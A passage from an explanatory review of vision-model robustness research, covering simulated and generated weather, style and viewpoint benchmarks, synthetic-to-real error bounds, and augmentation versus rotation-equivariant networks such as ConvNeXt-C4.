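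The average loss also doesn't show which kinds of questions were most affected. In simulated snow, the models lost 13.9 points on the basic questions and 6.7 on the hardest ones, and the pattern was the same in the other three driving conditions. He and colleagues note that the models had more to lose on the basic questions because they started higher. But an AI rater judged those questions the most relevant to safety, so a model with a respectable average might still fail on them.

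### What simulated weather leaves out

Real fog hides distant things more than near ones. The standard fog corruption treats the picture as flat, and the fog in GRAPE-Bench is a drifting layer of varying thickness that does not use the geometry of the scene. Tremblay and colleagues do model distance, for the haze that heavy rain produces. A pixel at distance $d$ keeps a fraction

$$L = e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d}$$

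of its original light, where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres an hour, and scattered daylight replaces part of what is lost. With $d$ in kilometres and a rainfall of 50 millimetres an hour, something 20 metres away keeps 92% of its light and something 200 metres away keeps 42%. A uniform veil would dim both equally.

The results on ACDC suggest that this matters. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ network for each condition, and the fog network did worst on people and bicycles. Its IoU for people was 53.5%, compared with 67.4% at night, 70.8% in rain and 78.2% in snow. They attribute this to low contrast combined with the few pixels a distant person takes up. Corruptions that use scene depth exist, and Agnihotri and colleagues plan to test them.

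Night scenes are unevenly lit as well as darker, because headlights and street lamps light some things strongly and leave others black. All five networks in the table of Cityscapes-trained models did worst at night. Even the network trained on night pictures had particular trouble with things that are usually unlit, such as traffic signs. Its IoU for signs was 54.4%, compared with at least 71.7% for the other three networks, each tested in the condition it was trained on. GRAPE-Bench approximates headlights, street lighting and glare in its simulated nights with rules of thumb, but neither study measures the effect of glare separately.

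Simulated snow usually falls without settling, as in GRAPE-Bench, where it consists only of flakes in the air. The real snow in ACDC may also cover the ground. The network trained on ACDC's snow images had the lowest scores for road and pavement, probably because the two look alike under snow. The difference was small for road (91.9%, against 92.8% or more elsewhere) and larger for pavement (70.9%, against 75.9% or more).

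Rain is the best-measured kind of bad weather. Tremblay and colleagues built a physics-based simulation of falling drops and the haze behind them, which they acknowledge leaves out wet surfaces, reflections and clouds. Real rainy pictures from nuScenes, a driving dataset, were dark and gloomy, with blurred drops on the lens and no visible falling rain. The simulation had therefore added streaks that the real pictures lacked and left out most of what made them look rainy.

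They trained a network to translate clear pictures into rainy-looking ones, to add the missing gloom and wetness. An object detector did about as badly on these pictures as on ones with simulated streaks and haze for rain at 100 millimetres an hour, and it did worse when both methods were combined. Some of that difficulty may be an artefact, because the network also blurred whole pictures, apparently to imitate the drops on the lens.

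The physical simulation underestimated how much rain harms object detection and greatly overestimated how much it harms distance estimation. Real rain halved the detector's score, from 32.5% to 16.3%, while the heaviest simulated storm, at 200 millimetres an hour, cut it by only about 41%. For a network that estimates distances, real rain raised the error by 19%, while the same simulated storm tripled it. The two tests used different pictures, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference in the distance errors.

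### Training on simulated weather

A simulation that predicts performance imperfectly may still be useful for training. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on 30,924 questions about altered videos, training it only to choose the right option. Its accuracy on the real driving videos rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, averaged over three runs. The gains were 5.5 percentage points in rain, 4.5 at night, 4.1 in snow and 2.8 in fog. The fine-tuned model came close to the accuracy of a version three times its size.

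It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the simulated weather, because He and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same questions with the clear videos. Training on such questions might have helped even without the weather. Most of the improvement on the two easier levels came within the first 3,000 questions, about a tenth of the total. That seems quick for learning to interpret rainy video but plausible for learning the question format.

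Their search for good training settings is better evidence of how well simulation works as a test. After two passes over the data, a run with a high learning rate and a run with a low one scored almost the same on held-out simulated videos, at 87.4% and 87.3%. On the real videos, the high-rate run scored 75.0%, worse than the untrained model, while the low-rate run scored 81.8%. Accuracy on simulated conditions did not reflect this difference of almost seven points. Once a model has trained on a simulation, its score on that simulation can keep rising while its real performance falls.

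One of their other methods comes closer to training for stability. A student copy of the model is given the altered video and generates its reasoning, while a frozen teacher copy is given the clear video. Training then pulls the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. A model already trained to reason about the altered videos had a real accuracy of 78.1%, and this method raised it to 80.4%. The teacher was also given the right answer, but a version without it did about as well, at 80.8%. The student also got an extra pass over the questions and some direct training on the answers, so consistency with the clear video may explain only part of the gain.

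Tremblay and colleagues give better evidence that training on simulated weather helps with the weather itself, because they tested on both clear and rainy real pictures. After training on rendered rain streaks and haze, their detector's score rose from 16.3% to 19.7% in real rain, but only from 32.5% to 33.5% in clear weather. A segmentation network's score rose from 18.7% to 25.6% in rain and fell from 40.8% to 39.0% in clear weather, although they had labelled only 25 pictures of each kind. A general benefit from extra training would probably have raised scores in both conditions. Even so, the detector's gain in rain was only about a fifth of the original gap between its clear and rainy scores, and Tremblay and colleagues call the improvements "quite modest".

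Training on simulated fog alone did not clearly help on ACDC. A network trained on Cityscapes pictures with added fog scored 45.6% in real fog, slightly below the 46.4% of a RefineNet trained on the clear originals. Another network, trained on both simulated fog and real foggy photographs from Zurich, scored 51.2%. Labelled pictures of real bad weather helped much more. Sakaridis and colleagues found that DeepLabv2 scored 38.0% on ACDC after training on Cityscapes, 47.1% after training on 100 labelled ACDC pictures, and 55.3% after training on all 1,600.

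## Generated changes of weather, style and viewpoint

Since 2022, researchers have built tests that are more realistic than the standard corruptions. The first used the depth of the scene, and later ones used image generators to add snow, imitate a painting or put an object in a strange setting. These tests expose failures that noise and blur don't. There is still little evidence that they predict real-world accuracy better than the standard corruptions do, mainly because hardly anyone has tested the same models on both generated changes and real photographs of those changes.

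### Fog and blur that follow the scene

In 2022, Kar, Yeo and colleagues, in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, introduced 20 corruptions, most of which use the three-dimensional layout of the scene. Their fog dims things with distance, as the rain haze simulated by Tremblay and colleagues does. Let $R(x)$ be the clear picture at pixel $x$, $d(x)$ the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows, and $A$ the brightness of the fog itself. The foggy picture is

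$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog.

Their blur depends on distance too. A program cuts the scene into layers by depth, keeps one layer in focus, blurs the others according to their distance from it, and recombines the layers. For datasets without depth measurements, such as ImageNet, a separate network estimates the depth.

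Kar and colleagues checked these corruptions against After Effects, a commercial visual-effects program, rather than real blurred or foggy photographs, because labelled ones are scarce and expensive to make. They put parts of 200 images out of focus with both methods, and a network that estimates which way each surface faces made similar errors on the two versions (a correlation of 0.80). This shows that their simulation matches a more expensive one, which is weaker evidence than matching real photographs.

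Kar and colleagues used real photographs in one of their comparisons. They took a network already trained on the flat corruptions and added the depth-based ones to its training. Its error fell by about a quarter on the After Effects images but rose from 23.7 to 24.7 degrees on OASIS, a set of ordinary photographs. The OASIS photographs don't necessarily contain fog or blur, and Kar and colleagues warn that results on them can vary a lot, so the rise may mean nothing. Still, anyone judging by the simulated images would have expected the error on photographs to fall too.

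### Snow and painting styles in graded strength

No simple formula describes snow gradually covering an animal. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, therefore used Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text. They proceeded as follows:

1. They adjusted the generator's internal "word" for each ImageNet class until its pictures looked more like ImageNet's. A standard ResNet-50 then recognised 74% of the generated pictures, up from 68%.
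2. For each class and each change, they trained a small add-on that captures the difference between, say, "ostrich" and "ostrich in heavy snow". With 100 classes and 14 changes, this took 1,400 add-ons.
3. They set the strength $s$ of the change by scaling the add-on. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $\Delta$ for the add-on, the altered generator is $\theta + s\Delta$. The benchmark goes from $s = 0$, which leaves the picture alone, to $s = 2.5$ in steps of 0.5.
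4. To keep the object in place, they started every picture in a series from the same noise and switched the add-on off for the first quarter of the steps, when the layout takes shape.

A strong change can still destroy the object. To filter out such pictures, Dünkel and colleagues measured how similar each one was to two text descriptions of the class and, using two different networks, to the unaltered picture. They dropped a picture if two of these four scores were too low. On pictures that people had labelled, this filter caught 88% of those that no longer showed the class and wrongly dropped 12% of the good ones. A filter that used only the text comparison caught 90% but wrongly dropped 36%. Many of those were hard pictures, and dropping them makes models look more robust than they are. In a final check of 300 pictures, people found three that did not show the class.

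The strength setting controls the size of the change only roughly. Raising it by 0.5 made the intended change stronger, as measured by CLIP, in only 73% of cases. People could clearly see the change in 24% of the pictures at strength 1 and in 84% at strength 2.5.

With a graded series, one can ask at what strength a model first goes wrong. For a classifier $f$, a series of pictures $X(s)$ and the true class $c$, the failure point is

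$$s^* = \min\{\,s : f(X(s)) \neq c\,\}.$$

If a model recognises a fox up to strength 1.5 but calls it something else at 2, its failure point for that fox is 2. In snow, failures increased gradually with strength. In the cartoon style, most failures occurred at a strength of around 1.5, possibly because models began to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

### Rankings that change with strength

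The benchmark covers more than 40 classifiers, eight styles and six kinds of bad weather. These are the accuracies of four of the models, averaged over all 14 changes:

| Model | Strength 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average of all six strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 89% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% | 85% |
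| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 69% | 81% |

ConvNeXt beats CLIP by three points on average but loses by three at the greatest strength. Assuming generated snow is a fair guide to real snow, someone who used the last column to choose a model for a place with heavy snow would pick the wrong one.

Rankings also changed within a single style. When Dünkel and colleagues compared architectures on painting-style pictures, the plain vision transformer did better than the others when the style was weak and worse when it was strong. They treated two models as different whenever their one-standard-error intervals didn't overlap. This is a loose test, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be due to chance. But chance does not explain why ConvNeXt and CLIP switched order, since there were about 32,000 pictures at each strength.

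The filter could inflate the scores of the CLIP and DINOv2 models in the test, because it uses CLIP and DINOv2 to keep only the pictures that these two networks still connect with the right class. Fewer than half of the 420,000 generated pictures passed. However, image-text models also did unusually well on other visual domains in the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, which used no such filter.

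Models also rank differently once ordinary accuracy is accounted for. DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, lost less accuracy than ConvNeXt relative to AlexNet's losses. But when Dünkel and colleagues subtracted what ordinary accuracy predicts, ConvNeXt ranked above DeiT3.

### Generated weather against real weather

Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather with OOD-CV, a collection that includes 500 real photographs of ten kinds of object in bad weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training pictures and tested it on both the generated pictures and the real photographs. Its accuracy on the generated pictures stayed at about 95% up to strength 1.5 and began to fall at 2. On the real photographs, its accuracy was 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog. Even at strength 3, the model was more accurate on the generated pictures than on the real photographs.

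They attribute the gap to other problems in the real photographs, where objects are often small, cropped or partly hidden. That is plausible, because a test that changes only the weather should be easier than one that combines it with other problems. Fog was the hardest condition in both sets, but the figure for real photographs is based on only 24 foggy images and could easily be off by 20 points.

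The larger limitation is that this check measured only one network's accuracy, so it can't show whether the models that do best in generated snow also do best in real snow. Someone choosing a model needs to know this. Dünkel and colleagues could have tested it by running many of their classifiers on the real photographs.

There is some evidence that the generated styles resemble real ones. A ResNet-50's accuracy on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6% after further training on an equal mix of generated pictures and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by two percentage points.

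### Hard but recognisable edits

CNS-Bench is designed to keep the contents of the picture unchanged, whereas Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) deliberately change them in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*. They look for edits that are hard for a model but leave the object recognisable. These edits are larger than tiny pixel changes but do not produce an entirely different kind of picture.

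They start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes ten edits, each of which adds another subject, changes the object's appearance or changes the setting. A second language model then measures how surprising each new caption is. This measure, perplexity, is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each of the $N$ words, given the words before it. A perplexity of 80 means that a typical word had a probability of about 1 in 80, and Sivakumar and colleagues discard captions above that.

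The method generates one picture from each remaining caption, and an object detector rejects any picture in which it can't find a dragonfly. Of the rest, the method keeps the picture on which ResNet-50, a fairly weak classifier, does worst, and uses its caption to start the next round. In the paper's example, after three rounds the dragonfly is perched on a porcelain teacup against a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. Perplexity measures only whether a sentence reads naturally, so a caption can have low perplexity and still describe a scene that no camera will ever record.

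Across four ImageNet classifiers, average accuracy was 77.0% after one edit, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. ResNet-50, which was used to choose the pictures, lowers this average, but stronger classifiers that played no part in the choice also lost accuracy with each edit. Models that answer questions about pictures lost about 23%. Adversarial training and strong augmentation did not significantly improve a ResNet-50.

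Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether classifiers are simply bad at generated pictures by generating some from the unedited captions. Accuracy fell by no more than 1% from its level on real photographs, and for some models it rose, so being generated is not enough to make a picture hard. However, each edited picture was chosen as the hardest of up to ten, while the unedited ones were not selected this way. A fairer control would be to generate ten dragonfly pictures from the unedited caption, keep the one on which ResNet-50 does worst, and see how far accuracy falls.

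People checked 699 of the edited pictures and found 79 where the object was missing but the detector had accepted the picture or would have. That is at least 13% of all those it accepted. The share could be higher in the final set, because ResNet-50 does worst on pictures like these, such as a dragonfly picture with no dragonfly in it. Even so, faults on that scale would explain only a small part of a fall to 24%.

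Other pictures contain a second object that a model could name instead. Adding a subject lowered accuracy more than changing the setting or the object's appearance. The edit that most often ranked as hardest across six classifiers was adding a hot-air balloon. ImageNet has a balloon class, so a model can correctly identify the balloon and still be marked wrong.

Sivakumar and colleagues compared the difficulty of generated pictures and real photographs. On the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, the models averaged 27.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A's own photographs and 22.6% on the generated pictures after three edits. The generated pictures were harder, but that does not show they were more realistic, and the researchers did not test whether models rank in the same order on both sets.

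### Small camera moves

Changes of viewpoint are easier to check on real objects, because anyone can film an object while walking round it. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a large collection of such videos, and 590,400 computer renderings of household products from all sides, to study nine networks. Each network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, which other programs use to classify or describe the picture.

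For a view $v$ with neighbouring views $N(v)$, the instability score is the average distance between the features of $v$ and those of its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{ins}(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)} d\big(f(v), f(u)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, which is zero when two feature vectors point in the same direction. Michalkiewicz and colleagues call a view unstable if its score is among the highest 3% for that network.

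Some unstable views are accidental, meaning that the camera happens to line up with the object and hides its shape, as when one looks at a painting from the side. Others are merely unusual. From the front, for example, a mattress can look like a closed laptop. Averaged over the nine networks, a simple classifier trained on the features was right this often:

| Pictures | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
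|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings | 94.2% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Real video frames | 97.4% | 87.8% | 75.0% |

Instability predicts errors on real pictures here, and the renderings gave much the same pattern as the videos. This is the closest agreement between artificial and real images among these studies. But the finding is about which views a given network gets wrong. The results can't show whether steadier networks are more accurate, because the threshold marks the same share of every network's views.

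The study also doesn't compare instability with the network's confidence, which may well fall on the same views. A painting seen from the side shows almost nothing, so a network would probably do badly on it even if its features barely changed. In the videos, blur and objects blocking the view caused some of the instability, along with the camera's movement.

The unstable views often differed between networks. On average, two networks' lists of accidental views shared 52% of the views that appeared on at least one of the lists. For unusual views, the average was only 12%, so Michalkiewicz and colleagues could not have used one network's list to find another's unstable views.

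### Side effects of image generators

Rendering a product from a new angle can change only the camera position, but generating an image from a text prompt may change more than the prompt specifies. Adding snow, for example, may also change the light or the background, because these differ in the snowy photographs used to train the generator. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects remain in CNS-Bench, so when a model fails on a snowy picture, the snow is not always the cause.

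Generators also reproduce only part of the variety in real photographs, even though their pictures now look better. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained classifiers entirely on pictures from 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real ImageNet photographs. When the generators worked from class names alone, the newer ones tended to produce worse classifiers, although newer generators follow instructions better. The generated shapes were fairly accurate, but textures and fine detail were poorer, and the pictures of each class were attractive but varied little. Detailed captions helped, but they came from real photographs, which someone who needs generated pictures may not have.

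Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured how useful the pictures are for training, so their results apply only indirectly to tests. The results still suggest that rebuilding a benchmark with a newer generator could make the pictures more convincing but less varied.

Tests made from generated pictures can be easier or harder than tests made from real ones. Generated weather was easier than real weather for the ResNet-50 in CNS-Bench. In *What's in Common?* (2025), a benchmark in which models compare several scenes, the artificial pictures were generally harder than the real ones. They included things models may rarely have seen, such as green marble backgrounds and a rubber duck the size of a remote control. A model's score on generated pictures therefore can't be used as an estimate of its accuracy on photographs.

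### Error on generated and on real images

In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) examined how closely error on generated pictures follows error on real ones. They had a vision-language model describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then had four recent generators recreate the photographs from the descriptions. One generator was so slow that it made only 1,000 of the 32,200 pictures.

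Many of the generated images look like photographs to a person, but a network could tell them from real ones almost perfectly. The total variation distance between the two collections is therefore close to 1, which makes a guarantee based on it practically useless.

Because generated pictures are easy to detect, a classifier could pass every test on them and still fail on every photograph, by deliberately giving the wrong answer whenever a picture is not generated. Odunlami and colleagues built something close to this by training a network on correctly labelled generated pictures and real photographs whose labels they had reversed. Its error was as low as 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real ones. They add that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network.

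They also prove a guarantee that excludes it. Let $f$ be the classifier's score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let $f^*$ be the true log-odds of the two classes. Suppose that these change by at most $L$ and $L^*$ per unit of distance between pictures. If the classifier gives the best possible answer on a generated picture $x$, it also does so on every picture closer to $x$ than

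$$r(x) = \min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L},\ \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}.$$

The classifier's error on real pictures is then at most the lowest possible error plus the share of real pictures that lie outside all these neighbourhoods.

Stability helps here because when the score changes slowly (a small $L$), each right answer extends to more of the surrounding pictures. But the classifier must also be right on $x$, with a score well away from zero. The theorem helps explain why a smooth classifier might carry over to real pictures, but it can't be used to predict how well, because nobody knows $L^*$ for photographs.

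Ordinary networks behaved much better than the worst case. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 architectures from 14 families on generated pictures alone and tested them on both generated and real ones. For each generator, the two error rates had a strong linear relationship. For the best generator, Qwen-Image, error on generated pictures explained 92% of the variance in error on real ones.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't test how CNS-Bench and the Goldilocks study use generators. The 90 networks were trained on generated pictures, so their error on such pictures was ordinary test error, and the result resembles the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on familiar and shifted data. In a stress test, the model has usually been trained on photographs, and the generated pictures add snow or a strange setting instead of recreating the original scene. The 90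 networks also ranged from very simple to modern designs, and such a mixed pool can easily produce a high correlation. Odunlami and colleagues themselves call error on generated pictures an unreliable proxy for real performance and recommend rigorous validation on real data.

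## Training a model to be invariant

Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models, and a model may be both stable and accurate simply because it is a good model. Training experiments can avoid this problem. Researchers take one network, train some copies to ignore a change such as blur or rotation, and check whether those copies do better on new pictures. This usually helped with changes similar to those used in training. It also helped a good deal on paintings and drawings, but hardly at all on shopfronts in another country. In a comparison from November 2026, training on rotated pictures made a network's answers much steadier but less accurate.

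### Altered copies and built-in symmetry

The usual way to make a model invariant is data augmentation, in which the developer adds altered copies of the training pictures and keeps the original labels. Training then penalises the model whenever an alteration leads to a wrong answer. This works for any alteration that a program can make, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will stay the same when a new picture is altered in the same way.

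The alternative is to build the symmetry into the network. A network is equivariant to rotation if turning the picture rearranges the network's internal features in a fixed way. Write $f(x)$ for the features, $R$ for a quarter-turn and $P$ for the rearrangement. Then for every picture $x$,

$$f(Rx) = P\,f(x).$$

Suppose four features measure how strongly a teapot's spout points right, up, left and down, and their values are 5, 1, 2 and 0. After a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the values are 0, 5, 1 and 2. The average is 2 both times, so a classifier that uses only the average gives the same answer. This kind of averaging is called pooling, and it turns equivariance into invariance. It also loses information, because a picture that scores 2 in every direction has the same average as the teapot.

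Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, point out that the designer of an equivariant network has to know the relevant transformations in advance. Quarter-turns are convenient because they only move pixels. Building in colour changes also works in controlled tests. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) describes a network with built-in structure for hue, saturation and brightness. It classified every picture correctly when all three shifted, while ordinary networks did not. But no simple rule turns a North American shopfront into a French one, so nobody can build that symmetry into a network.

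### What theory guarantees

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derived a bound on the gap between a network's average error on new pictures and its error on the altered training pictures. Write $\mathcal D$ for the distribution of ordinary pictures with their labels, and $\mathcal D'$ for the distribution of altered ones. The developer has a set $S$ of $m$ training pictures, makes $n$ altered copies of each using a random choice of alterations $E$, and obtains a trained network $W$. Then

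$$|\text{gap}| \le R\left(\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal D\,\|\,\mathcal D')} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}I(S;W)} + \frac1m\,\mathbb E\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\frac2n I_i(E;W)}\right).$$

$R$ measures how widely the loss varies, and it is ½ if the loss counts mistakes. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when altered pictures have the same distribution as ordinary ones. $I$ is mutual information. $I(S;W)$ measures how much the network depends on the particular training pictures, and $I_i(E;W)$ measures how much it depends on the particular alterations of picture $i$. The proof assumes that very large losses are rare, which is always true when the loss counts mistakes.

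Stronger alterations tend to make the network depend less on individual training pictures, which lowers the bound, but they also make the altered pictures less like the originals, which raises it. Bouyahia and colleagues suggest that this trade-off explains why mild augmentation tends to help and aggressive augmentation tends to hurt.

The penalty can be large for random quarter-turns. If every photograph is recognisably upright, only a quarter of the randomly turned copies are upright, and the divergence is $\log 4$. That divergence alone allows a gap of $\tfrac12\sqrt{2\log 4}$, or 83 percentage points, so the bound is almost uninformative. For tissue slides, which have no right way up, the divergence is zero.

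Even a tight bound would have limited use here. A small gap between the error on training pictures and the error on new ones doesn't mean a small error, because a network can do equally badly on both. The bound also covers only new pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Extending it to another source adds a term for the distance between the two sources, which for photographs is usually so large that the bound guarantees nothing. The exception is when deployment brings exactly the alterations used in training, because that term is then zero and the bound supports training on those alterations.

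### Corruptions that resemble the training alterations

Real deployments rarely match the training alterations exactly, so it matters how close the match has to be. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this for artificial corruptions. They started with a network that had seen only the most basic augmentation and used its last hidden layer as a list of features, $\hat f(x)$. They described an alteration $t$ by the average change that it makes to those features:

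$$f(t) = \mathbb E_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

Two alterations are similar if they change the features in similar ways, even when the programs behind them have nothing in common.

An augmentation method produces many different alterations, so Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between a whole method and a corruption. They sampled 100,000 alterations from the method and took the one closest to the corruption. With $A$ for the sample and $c$ for random versions of the corruption, the minimal sample distance is

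$$d = \min_{a\in A}\ \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb E_c[f(c)]\big\rVert .$$

They used the closest alteration instead of the average one because a few similar examples are enough. In a small test, they trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over the picture. The networks coped well with the noise unless its share of the training alterations was almost zero.

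The main experiment used nine simple operations, such as shifting the picture sideways or inverting its bright pixels, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible combinations. Networks tended to make fewer errors on a corruption when their training alterations were closer to it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 standard corruptions. It was weak for brightness, possibly because brightness already varies so much between pictures.

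A broad combination of image changes seems to do well because some of them resemble the corruptions used in testing, rather than simply because variety is good for training. Adding sideways shifts brought the training closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise, since shifted copies laid on top of one another look like motion blur. Inverting bright pixels brought it closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur.

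If similarity explains the success of augmentation, the gains should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues therefore built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like the standard ones, with strengths chosen so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found both sets about equally hard. They fixed the selection method before seeing how the augmented networks did. These are the error rates on ImageNet:

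| Training | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, cut the error by 8.8 points on the standard corruptions but by only 1.1 on the new ones. DeepAugment with AugMix kept more than half of its gain on the new corruptions, although its training settings differed from the baseline's, so the comparison is not exact. Its gains also varied widely, from 31 points on one new kind of noise to about 2 on a pattern called "inverse sparkles".

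Five robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently perform worse on the new corruptions than on the standard ones, so the new set is probably not harder in general. The broad methods seem to give some protection against corruptions they were not designed for. But a good score on the standard set is poor evidence of that protection, because the alterations used in training may resemble those in the test.

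The same problem now arises without deliberate augmentation. Zimmermann (2025) notes in *LAION-C* that large web image datasets already contain blur and JPEG artefacts. A recent model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar images.

### Paintings, shopfronts and clothes

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence that training on artificial changes can help with natural ones. They introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training picture through a network that compresses or sharpens images, while randomly damaging that network so that the picture comes out distorted but recognisable. They combined it with AugMix, which applies several simple operations at random and blends the results.

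They tested networks on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions, and on shopfronts from Google StreetView. For the shopfronts, they trained networks to recognise 20 types of business in North America and then tested them in France. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50s:

| Training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
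|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Painting styles | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | not tested | not tested |

The combined method cut the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points and left accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. Taori and colleagues later added these networks to their comparison and found an effective robustness of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network, ResNeXt-101. Training on artificial distortions can therefore bring large gains on natural shifts, where the images are unaltered.

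The gain did not extend to other natural shifts. On ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, Taori and colleagues found no effective robustness from the same training. On the French shopfronts, DeepAugment alone did worse than ordinary training. AugMix did 1.3 points better than ordinary training there, but it was also slightly better on the familiar shopfronts.

Hendrycks and colleagues found much the same with photographs of clothes that varied in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. Training on pictures with random rectangles erased, which should prepare a network for partly hidden clothes, raised the score on heavily hidden ones from 41.2 to 42.6. That gain of 1.4 points was barely larger than the 1.3-point gain on familiar pictures.

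The proposed explanation is that ordinary networks rely heavily on surface texture, which paintings and embroidery change completely and DeepAugment also distorts. Training on artificial distortions also helped on 1,000 naturally blurred photographs, where the combined method had the lowest error of all. French pharmacies differ from American ones in design rather than texture, so distorting pictures of American pharmacies doesn't show a model what French ones look like.

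This fits the similarity account, and Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity may explain why the two groups reached such different conclusions about synthetic tests. But they did not measure the distance between DeepAugment's distortions and real paintings, so the explanation is still a conjecture. Taori and colleagues' results on ImageNet-R also fit the similarity account. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35 overall, but 0.76 among models made robust by methods other than adversarial training or extra data.

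Training on more varied real pictures helped far more than training on distorted ones. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures cut a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram has plenty of paintings and drawings like those in ImageNet-R, so the test images were probably not very different from that model's training data.

### A rotation-equivariant ConvNeXt

Hardly any of these experiments measured how steady the trained networks' answers were. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis did in *Benefit of Structured Representations* (November 2026), which tested both augmentation and built-in symmetry. They built ConvNeXt-C4, a version of the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt that is equivariant to quarter-turns and has a sixth of the parameters. Each of its layers keeps separate features for four orientations and applies the same filters to all four, rotated to match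 each orientation.

They trained four versions from scratch on nine datasets, which ranged from about 3,300 training pictures to 262,000, with three runs on each. One was the ordinary ConvNeXt and another was the same network trained with random quarter-turns. The other two were ConvNeXt-C4 with its orientation features passed on to the classifier, and ConvNeXt-C4 with a final step that removes orientation and so makes it fully invariant:

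| Version | Answers unchanged by quarter-turns | Mean accuracy, nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 66% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt, trained on turned copies | 90% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-C4, orientation kept | 69% | 67.5% |
| ConvNeXt-C4, orientation removed | 100% by construction | 62.5% |

Training on rotated copies of images raised the share of answers that stayed the same under rotation from 66% to 90%, but it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, with declines on all nine datasets. The most accurate version was only slightly more stable than the ordinary network. Of the first three versions, the one most stable under rotation was the least accurate.

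These accuracies are for pictures in their usual orientation, so the ranking could change for a camera that is often on its side. The stability figures come from a separate test of the trained networks, and only those for the first three versions were measured. Still, comparing the first two versions gives strong evidence that greater stability does not by itself bring greater accuracy, because they have the same architecture and differ only in the turned copies.

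The turned copies lowered the score by 0.5 points for pictures of food and 0.7 for tissue slides, but by 13.1 for aircraft, which are nearly always the right way up. This is roughly what we would expect from the divergence term in the theory. Milder rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered the ordinary ConvNeXt's score by only 2.0 points on average.

ConvNeXt-C4's advantage seems to come from needing less data. It led ConvNeXt by 10.3 points on average, but the lead shrank by 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in training pictures, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 pictures. When Hölzl and colleagues first trained both networks on ImageNet and then adapted them to the nine datasets, ConvNeXt led by 2.8 points.

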